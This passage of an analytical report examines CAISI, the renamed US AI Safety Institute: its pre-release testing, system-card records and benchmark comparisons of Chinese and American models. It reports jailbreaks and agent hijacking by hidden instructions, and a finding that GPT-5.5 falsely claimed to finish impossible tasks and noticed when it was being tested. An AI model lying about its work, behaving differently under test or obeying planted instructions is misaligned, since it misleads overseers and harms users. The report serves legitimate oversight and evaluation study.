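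It is also hard to tell how much of the work the US institute did. OpenAI separates the two institutes' contributions fairly clearly. CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent's security, and UK AISI did most of the reported work on biological safeguards. Anthropic mentions only "government red-teamers", so either institute could have found the jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards. Readers can confidently credit only one repair to CAISI's own discovery, the one OpenAI made within a business day.

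Companies also have good reasons to report a flaw after fixing it and keep quiet about one they can't fix. Some of this silence protects the public, because describing an open flaw could help attackers. OpenAI did disclose the GPT-5 jailbreak before it had finished the patch, and Anthropic mentioned one it was still working on, but both companies presented these as repairs in progress. Neither has published a full count of the flaws the institutes reported that shows how many are still open, and OpenAI did not say in its September account whether the GPT-5 patch worked.

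Even a complete list of repairs would not show how safe a system is now. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* points out that after OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities red teamers had found, nobody outside the company knew how hard it would be to find new ones. UK AISI has since published a partial answer. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

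That improvement has not extended to every model and subject. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that in 2026 UK AISI took only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful hacking requests to GPT-5.5, and that it could not verify OpenAI's final fix. In September 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of British pre-release testing. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, this meant UK AISI could not test the model while the company could still change its safeguards before launch.

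## Testing after the institute became CAISI in 2025

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI and changed its mission. He kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. He added several tasks concerning foreign AI models and foreign regulation, and left out the broader study of AI safety. CAISI has continued to test American models before release. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, but few of the findings are public.

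### What Lutnick kept, dropped and added

The old institute studied and defined the risks of AI systems and offered guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). When the Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, its plans also included standards for authenticating AI-generated content.

In the U.S. Department of Commerce statement, Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not say which standards he meant. US AISI had no regulatory power, and its guidelines were voluntary.

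The tasks listed in the same statement are much closer to the old mission. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models, write guidelines and work with other agencies. Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and US AISI had already tested models for risks in all three areas.

The word "demonstrable" could narrow CAISI's work considerably. Testers can already demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model might deceive its developers or escape their control. An official who disliked such research could use the word to exclude it. However, a risk can become demonstrable as models improve, and Lutnick's "such as" allows CAISI to study other subjects.

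The word "safety" appears in the U.S. Department of Commerce statement only in the institute's old name. Lutnick wrote instead about "security", which usually means protection against people who attack or misuse a system. Safety also covers unintended harm, such as when an agent deletes a user's files because it misunderstood an instruction. The list also omits AI development, which US AISI had tested Sonnet and o1 for in 2024.

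Most of the new tasks concern other countries. CAISI has to assess what foreign AI systems can do, how widely people are adopting them, and how the United States is doing in international competition. It also looks for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone can trigger later. Lutnick asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

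CAISI became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. This is convenient for companies that would otherwise have to deal with several departments separately. But CAISI now has to both test American companies' models and defend those companies' interests abroad. These duties could conflict, because a severe finding about an American model could help a foreign regulator argue for stricter rules.

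### What the AI Action Plan added

In July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. One section calls for the government to be "at the Forefront of Evaluating National Security Risks in Frontier Models". It comes between sections on export controls and biosecurity, so the White House treated testing as part of national security policy.

The plan gave CAISI a large part in this work. Cybersecurity Dive, a news site, reported that CAISI was to evaluate these risks together with the companies that develop frontier models. Curl, who sorted the plan's recommendations by agency, lists the risks as cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive, which is a longer list than Lutnick's. His index also gives CAISI a part in these tasks:

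- publishing guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and holding meetings on the subject twice a year
- developing technical standards for high-security data centers
- helping to update the government's instructions for responding to cyberattacks so that they cover AI

These are sizeable jobs for a small unit, and they have little to do with testing models before release.

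The White House also wanted CAISI to study political content. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the plan's call for CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and publish the results "as appropriate". US AISI's published tests of Sonnet and o1 had not covered anything similar. Steptoe points out that CAISI cannot write regulations, but that its evaluations could prompt other agencies to do so if they reveal risks that existing rules could address.

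In the same plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that use AI. *Trump's Plan for AI*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. This part of the plan had no direct effect on CAISI's tests, but it showed which risks the administration no longer wanted NIST to discuss.

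### Early judgments of the change

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and took it as evidence that both parties supported the work. Carvao (2025) disagreed in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*. He saw a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

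Both judgments date from CAISI's first weeks, before anyone could see what it would do. Axios reported that CAISI kept testing models and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely, although people had expected it to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI. A briefing paper by the House Science Committee (January 2026) described CAISI as a center of technical expertise that tests the most advanced American and foreign models.

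NIST treated the work as continuous. In September 2025, less than four months after the renaming, it wrote that CAISI had been helping American developers with AI security "for the last year". Some of the staff also stayed, though the directors changed more often. Paul Christiano, who previously led work on model alignment at OpenAI, joined US AISI as head of AI safety in 2024. He still had that title in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, even though the unit's name no longer included "safety". Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was continuing its frontier testing and research as before.

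### More than 40 evaluations

On 5 May 2026 NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not give a figure for published evaluations, which are far fewer. In 2024 US AISI published the two joint reports on Sonnet and o1. CAISI has since published evaluations of Chinese models, but it appears to have published nothing as detailed about an American model tested before release.

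The figure of 40 may include all three kinds of work under the agreements: evaluation before release, assessment after release, and other research. NIST gave the figure straight after a sentence about these three. NIST also did not explain how it counts evaluations. If CAISI tests one model for both biology and hacking, that could count as one evaluation or two, and testing an updated version might add another.

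Judging whether CAISI sped up or slowed down requires knowing when the count of 40 evaluations began. The average would be about two a month over 20 months if the count began with the first agreements in August 2024, but nearly four a month if it began with the new name in June 2025. The slower rate seems more likely, because NIST had already credited CAISI with work from before the renaming. Either rate would be impressive for studies as detailed as those of 2024, but many of the evaluations may have been quick automated tests, so the total is weak evidence of how thorough they were.

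Even with these uncertainties, the figure is good evidence that testing continued in 2025. The reference to unreleased models is the strongest part of that evidence, because CAISI could not have tested them without a developer's help.

### CAISI in the developers' system cards

CAISI publishes little about American models, so the best public record of its tests is in developers' system cards. The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreements with CAISI throughout, because Google, Microsoft and xAI did not announce theirs until May 2026. It runs from ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

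| Model | Date | Developer | Test by CAISI before release | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | OpenAI | Early access, but red teaming only after release | CAISI found two security flaws, which OpenAI fixed |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | OpenAI | Early access | OpenAI had signed an updated agreement with CAISI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Anthropic | Unclear | The outside alignment testers were UK AISI and Apollo Research |
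| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, on biology | Less than a page on red teaming with CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | OpenAI | Yes, on biology and hacking | No broad increase in biology; better at hacking than earlier GPT models |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic | Apparently tested, but perhaps not before release | Several vulnerabilities from UK AISI and none from CAISI, according to Transformer |
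| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear | The same, according to Transformer |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear | The introduction thanks outside testers without naming them |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | Unclear | The outside tests of biology and hacking ability are by SecureBio and Irregular |

CAISI may have tested a model marked "unclear", because a developer can leave a test out of its card, and some cards credit outside testers only in general terms. Writing about Gemini 3, thezvi was disappointed by how little Google revealed about outside testing and could not see why it did not name the testers.

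The GPT-5.5 system card gives the fullest account of CAISI's testing. OpenAI gave CAISI two versions of the model, one close to the launch version and one that refused fewer requests. This was better access than in the 2024 test of o1, when OpenAI supplied an early version that had trouble using tools.

For biology, CAISI worked with other parts of the government to test whether GPT-5.5 could give technical help to experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It found no sign of "a broad increase" in such abilities compared with a version of GPT-5 without trained refusals. These scenarios are much closer to a real threat than the multiple-choice questions of 2024, but they do not measure how much the model would help a novice.

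GPT-5 was more than eight months old by then, so the comparison could show changes that had built up over several releases. But "broad" is vague, because the model might have improved substantially at one or two dangerous tasks without a broad increase. OpenAI did not publish scores that would let readers judge.

GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of capture-the-flag hacking tasks and on a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities. Specialists also worked with the model directly, mainly using the launch version and switching to the version with fewer refusals when it refused. They saw a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and in choosing targets. The 2024 tests had not covered choosing targets, which is an important part of a real attack.

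UK AISI tested the same model, and OpenAI reported UK AISI's results in far more detail. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% (±12.9 points) of expert-level hacking tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% (±19.8 points) for GPT-5.4. In one of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would have taken an expert an estimated 20 hours. Neither GPT-5.4 nor GPT-5.3-Codex had completed it. UK AISI thought this might mean that GPT-5.5 could attack a small, poorly defended company network without human help once it had access. But the simulation had no active defenses, and the model failed a separate test on an industrial control system.

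Without CAISI's scores, it is hard to tell whether the two institutes disagreed. One success in ten could be what CAISI's specialists meant by a marginal increase, or CAISI may have used easier tasks on which the older model already did well.

### Vulnerabilities from Britain and none from CAISI

In July 2026 Transformer observed that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer took this as a sign that UK AISI was better at sharing research and testing models, and that it often found weaknesses other agencies missed.

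The comparison concerns vulnerabilities, so it does not show that CAISI failed to test these models or found nothing about their abilities. Transformer itself reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline in June. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI similarly reports that UK AISI tested the model's cyber safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, but mentions CAISI only for tests of the model's abilities.

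CAISI often receives versions of models with reduced or removed safeguards, which may partly explain the lack of recent findings about safeguard weaknesses. These versions are ideal for finding out what a model can do, but testers cannot find holes in safeguards that the developer has switched off. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 showed that it has people who can find such weaknesses, so the lack of recent findings may also reflect what it chose to test or what the companies chose to report.

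In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI described separate biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, and CAISI, and separate hacking tests by Irregular, a security company, CAISI and UK AISI. The GPT-6 Astra card, published two months after Transformer's article, again described SecureBio's and Irregular's tests of these abilities, but included no results from either government institute alongside them.

The omission is more serious because Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Officials presumably wanted to know about this before the release, and may well have run their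 own tests. In June, the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and the new NSA-led review of frontier models' hacking abilities relies on a classified test. OpenAI may therefore have had findings that it could not share, or CAISI may have had a smaller role.

Transformer had contrasted an informative British institute with a silent American one. That contrast was probably weaker by the autumn, because Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testing before the model's release.

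### Risks outside the new list

Americans for Responsible Innovation was largely right about the tests themselves. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 for the two kinds of ability that officials had worried about most in 2024, using a more suitable version of the model and arguably better methods. Carvao's view is a better fit for some of the subjects surrounding the tests.

AI development, which US AISI tested in 2024, is the clearest example of a subject missing from CAISI's published tests. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, CAISI's tests cover only biology and hacking, and all the self-improvement results come from OpenAI's own tests. The same is true of the self-improvement results for Astra. CAISI may be studying the subject privately. An outside check would be more valuable now than in 2024, when agents struggled with machine learning tasks that took a human expert an hour.

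Another gap is alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested GPT-5.5 before release. The model lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of trials, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Apollo also found signs that the model often recognized it was being tested, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring. This problem is demonstrable in the ordinary sense, but it does not fit easily under cybersecurity, biosecurity or chemical weapons.

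US AISI did not test Sonnet or o1 for alignment in 2024, so it would be unfair to say that CAISI dropped the subject. But Anthropic had UK AISI and Apollo test the alignment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which shows that a government institute can do this work. US AISI might have started testing alignment too if it had kept its broader mission.

The largest change is that the public learns less about the tests. The report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) is at least 46 pages long and gives scores, margins of error and the testers' mistakes. A company document describes CAISI's work on GPT-5.5 in a few short paragraphs, with no scores. Carvao predicted that the renaming would push aside priorities including public accountability, and the record supports him on that point.

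### DualChem

CAISI has also helped develop new tests, including DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI introduced on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from a research agreement that Scale and CAISI announced in February 2025, when CAISI was still US AISI. According to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

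DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesizing chemicals. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and ambiguous, while earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, like those US AISI took from HarmBench in 2024. As an example of an ambiguous question, Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, cited one about how to synthesize a protein, which could produce something useful or something dangerous.

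Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem's 600 questions. On average, the models answered about 50% correctly, and the best answered about 67%. The standard error of a 50% score on 600 questions is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600), or about two percentage points, compared with more than seven for a typical score on the 40 Cybench tasks. The 17-point gap between the best models and the average is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and DualChem should detect much smaller differences between models than the hacking tests of 2024 could.

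The security implications of a 67% score are less clear. Sehwag said the team wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model, but the share of correct answers does not measure this directly. A novice may not know which questions to ask, recognize a wrong answer or have the equipment to use a correct one. FedScoop's report gives no score for human chemists, so it is hard to say whether the best models are close to expert level.

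The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it still answered in most cases, which surprised Sehwag most. Answering is not necessarily a fault, because most people who ask such questions are probably students or working chemists, and a model that refused them all would be useless to them. But the researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and they found no such pattern.

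In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI avoided judging what a model ought to refuse and used only requests that models normally refused. With DualChem, testers can compare a model's refusals with experts' ratings of the danger. This is useful for chemistry, where banning a whole topic would block much legitimate work, but the results depend on whether the experts' ratings are sound.

Scale has kept the questions private, as UK AISI did with some of its hacking tasks, so that developers cannot train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, but this also prevents outside chemists from examining the questions or the ratings. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could build similar tests in any other field the government cared about, though this first one took 20 months from the announcement of the partnership.

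## Published comparisons of Chinese and American models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published at least five evaluations of Chinese models, including one jointly with UK AISI. They cover models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3 when the institutes tested it.

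For pre-deployment tests, CAISI depends on developers that have signed agreements with it. Chinese developers have signed none, but their models are usually public before CAISI starts testing, so it can evaluate them without permission and has no company secrets to protect when it publishes. However, it gets no help from the developers' engineers, and its findings come too late to change the release. Unlike the results of pre-deployment tests, these findings are written for officials who want to know how the United States is doing against China and for businesses deciding which model to use.

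CAISI's relations with American developers still matter for these comparisons. For example, the ability tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* used versions of three American models without the filters that ordinary customers face.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

CAISI published its first comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), no government agency had previously published such a broad assessment of DeepSeek against American frontier models.

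The best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best model, on almost every benchmark. CAISI found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. According to scores CAISI published that December, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the Cybench hacking tasks and V3.1 solved 40%, but V3.1 was only about a point behind the best American model on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

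The 2025 results show that the best American models were ahead of DeepSeek's, but they do not show this for American open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss is the closest equivalent to DeepSeek's models because it is also open-weight. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat it on six of the eight benchmarks in the December table and lost only on the two hacking tests.

CAISI also found that one American model, which Axios identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. CAISI compared the cost of completing the tasks, so a model with a lower price per token could still cost more if it used more tokens.

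Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. The announcement gives the ratio but not the two rates. The American average was presumably no higher than about 8%, since no rate can exceed 100%, but DeepSeek's rate could have been anywhere from a few percent to nearly 100%.

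DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. CAISI was concerned about this partly because downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

### What the jailbreak figures compare

In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was not DeepSeek's weakest model. The American figure combines several models, though, so one of them could have responded much more often than 8% of the time. Eric Hartford, a developer who makes models without built-in refusals, argues in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that gpt-oss is very easy to jailbreak, but he gives no figures.

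CAISI probably also set up the American and Chinese models differently. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI explains that it accessed American models through hosted services and left the public-facing filters on when testing safeguards. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. If CAISI did the same in 2025, the American models were protected by both trained refusals and filters, while DeepSeek's had only trained refusals.

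This is still a reasonable comparison for judging criminal misuse, because a criminal can run DeepSeek's model without filters. It may even make the model look safer than it is, since anyone with the weights can also remove the trained refusals. CAISI makes this point about open-weight models in general and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them.

A business building a product on DeepSeek's model would probably add its own filters, as Hartford recommends, so it needs to know how well the model and filters work together. The 94% and 8% figures do not show this, nor do they show which company trained its model better to refuse. To compare the training, CAISI would have to switch off the American filters too, or test DeepSeek's model against a downloaded copy of gpt-oss. CAISI cautions in the GLM-5.2 report that tests through the Chinese developers' own services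 might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In December 2025 CAISI published a shorter evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 at hacking and software engineering. Few people had adopted it a month after its release, when it had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage.

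Kimi's political answers varied greatly with the language. It agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, about 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A single ratio, like the one in the DeepSeek announcement, can therefore be of little use to someone who uses a model in only one language. CAISI warned readers not to compare the scores with its earlier ones because it had expanded its set of questions since September.

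CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It again found the model to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller gap, with V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The table shows CAISI's scores.

| Subject | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
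| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated) | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
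| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

The finding on cost had reversed since 2025. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, on tasks that both could solve. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI left out two other benchmarks, one because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini and the other because its scoring did not suit the method.

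### How CAISI estimated the lag

To turn scores on many benchmarks into a number of months, CAISI borrowed item response theory, a method that exam designers use to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is. The models are the students, and the benchmark tasks are the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

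When ability (θ) equals difficulty (δ), the model succeeds half the time. CAISI found the values of ability and difficulty that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of the five subjects. It then converted ability to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. Finally, CAISI plotted each country's best models by release date and measured how much earlier American models had reached the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

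The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, but V4 Pro's results were very uneven. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, who write a newsletter on open models, object in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026) that these last three benchmarks explain the huge difference in overall scores. The weighting supports their objection, since the three carry half the total weight, counting only the nine benchmarks in the table. The hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 were each V4 Pro's only benchmark in their subject, and PortBench was one of two in software.

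Brand and Lambert also point out that CAISI ran only part of the hacking test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI discloses all of this in its evaluation. It also says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good answer to any suspicion that it picked benchmarks on which DeepSeek did badly. As with DualChem, keeping PortBench private prevents developers from training on it, but it also means outsiders can't check it.

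Brand and Lambert also object to the agent software. CAISI gave every model the same simple agent and a fixed budget of tokens, while developers train their models to work in more elaborate coding tools. Identical conditions may therefore hold some models back more than others. Brand and Lambert want testers to use the tools and prompts that work best with each model, but they disagree on what this would reveal. Brand believes open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

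In its next estimate, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, down from eight in its previous estimate. Yet GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on the software, science and mathematics benchmarks that both models took. It did better at hacking, scoring 39% to V4 Pro's estimated 32%. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had one of its worst results, and added a new hacking benchmark. Some of the apparent catching up may therefore come from the change of benchmarks.

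### Independent estimates

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks with a similar method. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that the group had estimated the gap at three months in October 2025. The four-month estimate, which covers V4 Pro's period, is about half of CAISI's.

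Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones, while CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones. In a separate analysis by country, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That average is close to CAISI's figure of eight months.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covered only hacking. It put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on the study's 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. CAISI had matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to the same model. The gap was wider in a long simulated attack, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven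 months older. Clark, whose company, Anthropic, sells closed models, suspects that open models generalize less well than their scores suggest.

The blogger scaling01 published *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The post distinguishes two kinds of lag. The first, which CAISI measures, is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The second is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which requires a forecast. The post estimates the first at around five months for Kimi K3 and the second at about 11 months for Chinese models in general, so "eight months behind" need not mean that China will catch up in eight months.

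| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the American frontier, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open with closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
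| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, using Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3, using the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

The last two rows concern the same model. scaling01 distrusts the smaller figure because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Other measures do not give a lag in months. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7% in March. Even a small lead in score can take months to close if scores rise slowly near the top of the scale.

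CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro is at the high end but not an outlier. Most of these estimates put the best Chinese models of mid-2026 four to eight months behind. By giving a single figure, CAISI made the gap look more certain than it was.

### Kimi K3 and the case for absolute measures

Kimi K3 made the eight-month figure look out of date within three months. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the model ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a public leaderboard, and cost 40% less. Axios suggested that the American lead might have disappeared.

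UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July, a week after the model's release. It covered only hacking, and found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any program the attacker likes, while the leading models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

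The institutes called these results preliminary. They estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on that benchmark, while CAISI's own report earlier that month had given it 21.4%. They did not explain the difference, which is small compared with Kimi K3's distance from the frontier but about a third of its eight-point lead over GLM-5.2.

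Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, as GPT-5.5 had in April in what appears to be the same simulation. There were no active defenders. The institutes similarly concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once inside. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had argued in June that officials should look at what Chinese systems can do, not just how far behind they are. The Kimi K3 results support this. The existence of a better American hacking model does not protect a company with poor defenses. The lag is more useful for judging how long defenders have to prepare before the abilities of today's closed models become available without filters, which is how UK AISI used its own estimate of the lag.

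### Officials, supporters and critics

In CAISI's announcement of the 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation tested only three models from one Chinese company, which is too few to support such a broad conclusion about foreign AI. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies compared the Chinese models to "Huawei on steroids". Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the report would win bipartisan support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices.

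In a letter to two White House officials on 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing, after reports that the administration had told it to stop. He praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese and American models and for describing security flaws that businesses could then avoid. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out after his letter.

Hartford called the 2025 evaluation a political "hit piece". He is right that CAISI presented no evidence of backdoors or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, but CAISI did not claim in its announcement to have found any. He also accused CAISI of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded model, which does not. He invited readers to check this by monitoring their network traffic, but this test would not detect the problem CAISI measured. An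 agent running on a company's own computer can still send out passwords if it follows instructions hidden in an email.

Some of his other objections are mistaken or only partly right. He complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but one of the four American models, gpt-oss, was open. CAISI did leave out Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, which would have helped show whether weak safeguards were specific to Chinese models or common among open models. He also asks why CAISI tested for Chinese political bias but not American bias. The White House had asked for tests of Chinese bias in its AI Action Plan, which explains the choice but does not make the testing balanced.

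CAISI does not seem to have answered its critics directly, but its later reports are less open to the charge of bias. It credited V4 Pro with lower costs and called GLM-5.2's results on safeguards and security "mixed". None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, although American closed models resisted for longer when CAISI tailored attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, even under a jailbreak, but never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks as an agent and stated no harmful purpose.

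The older results are still cited, however. In June 2026, CNAS repeated in the present tense that DeepSeek-based agents were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. That figure came from R1-0528, which was by then a year old. CAISI's published evaluation of V4 Pro contained no hijacking results to replace it.

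## Who may see the results

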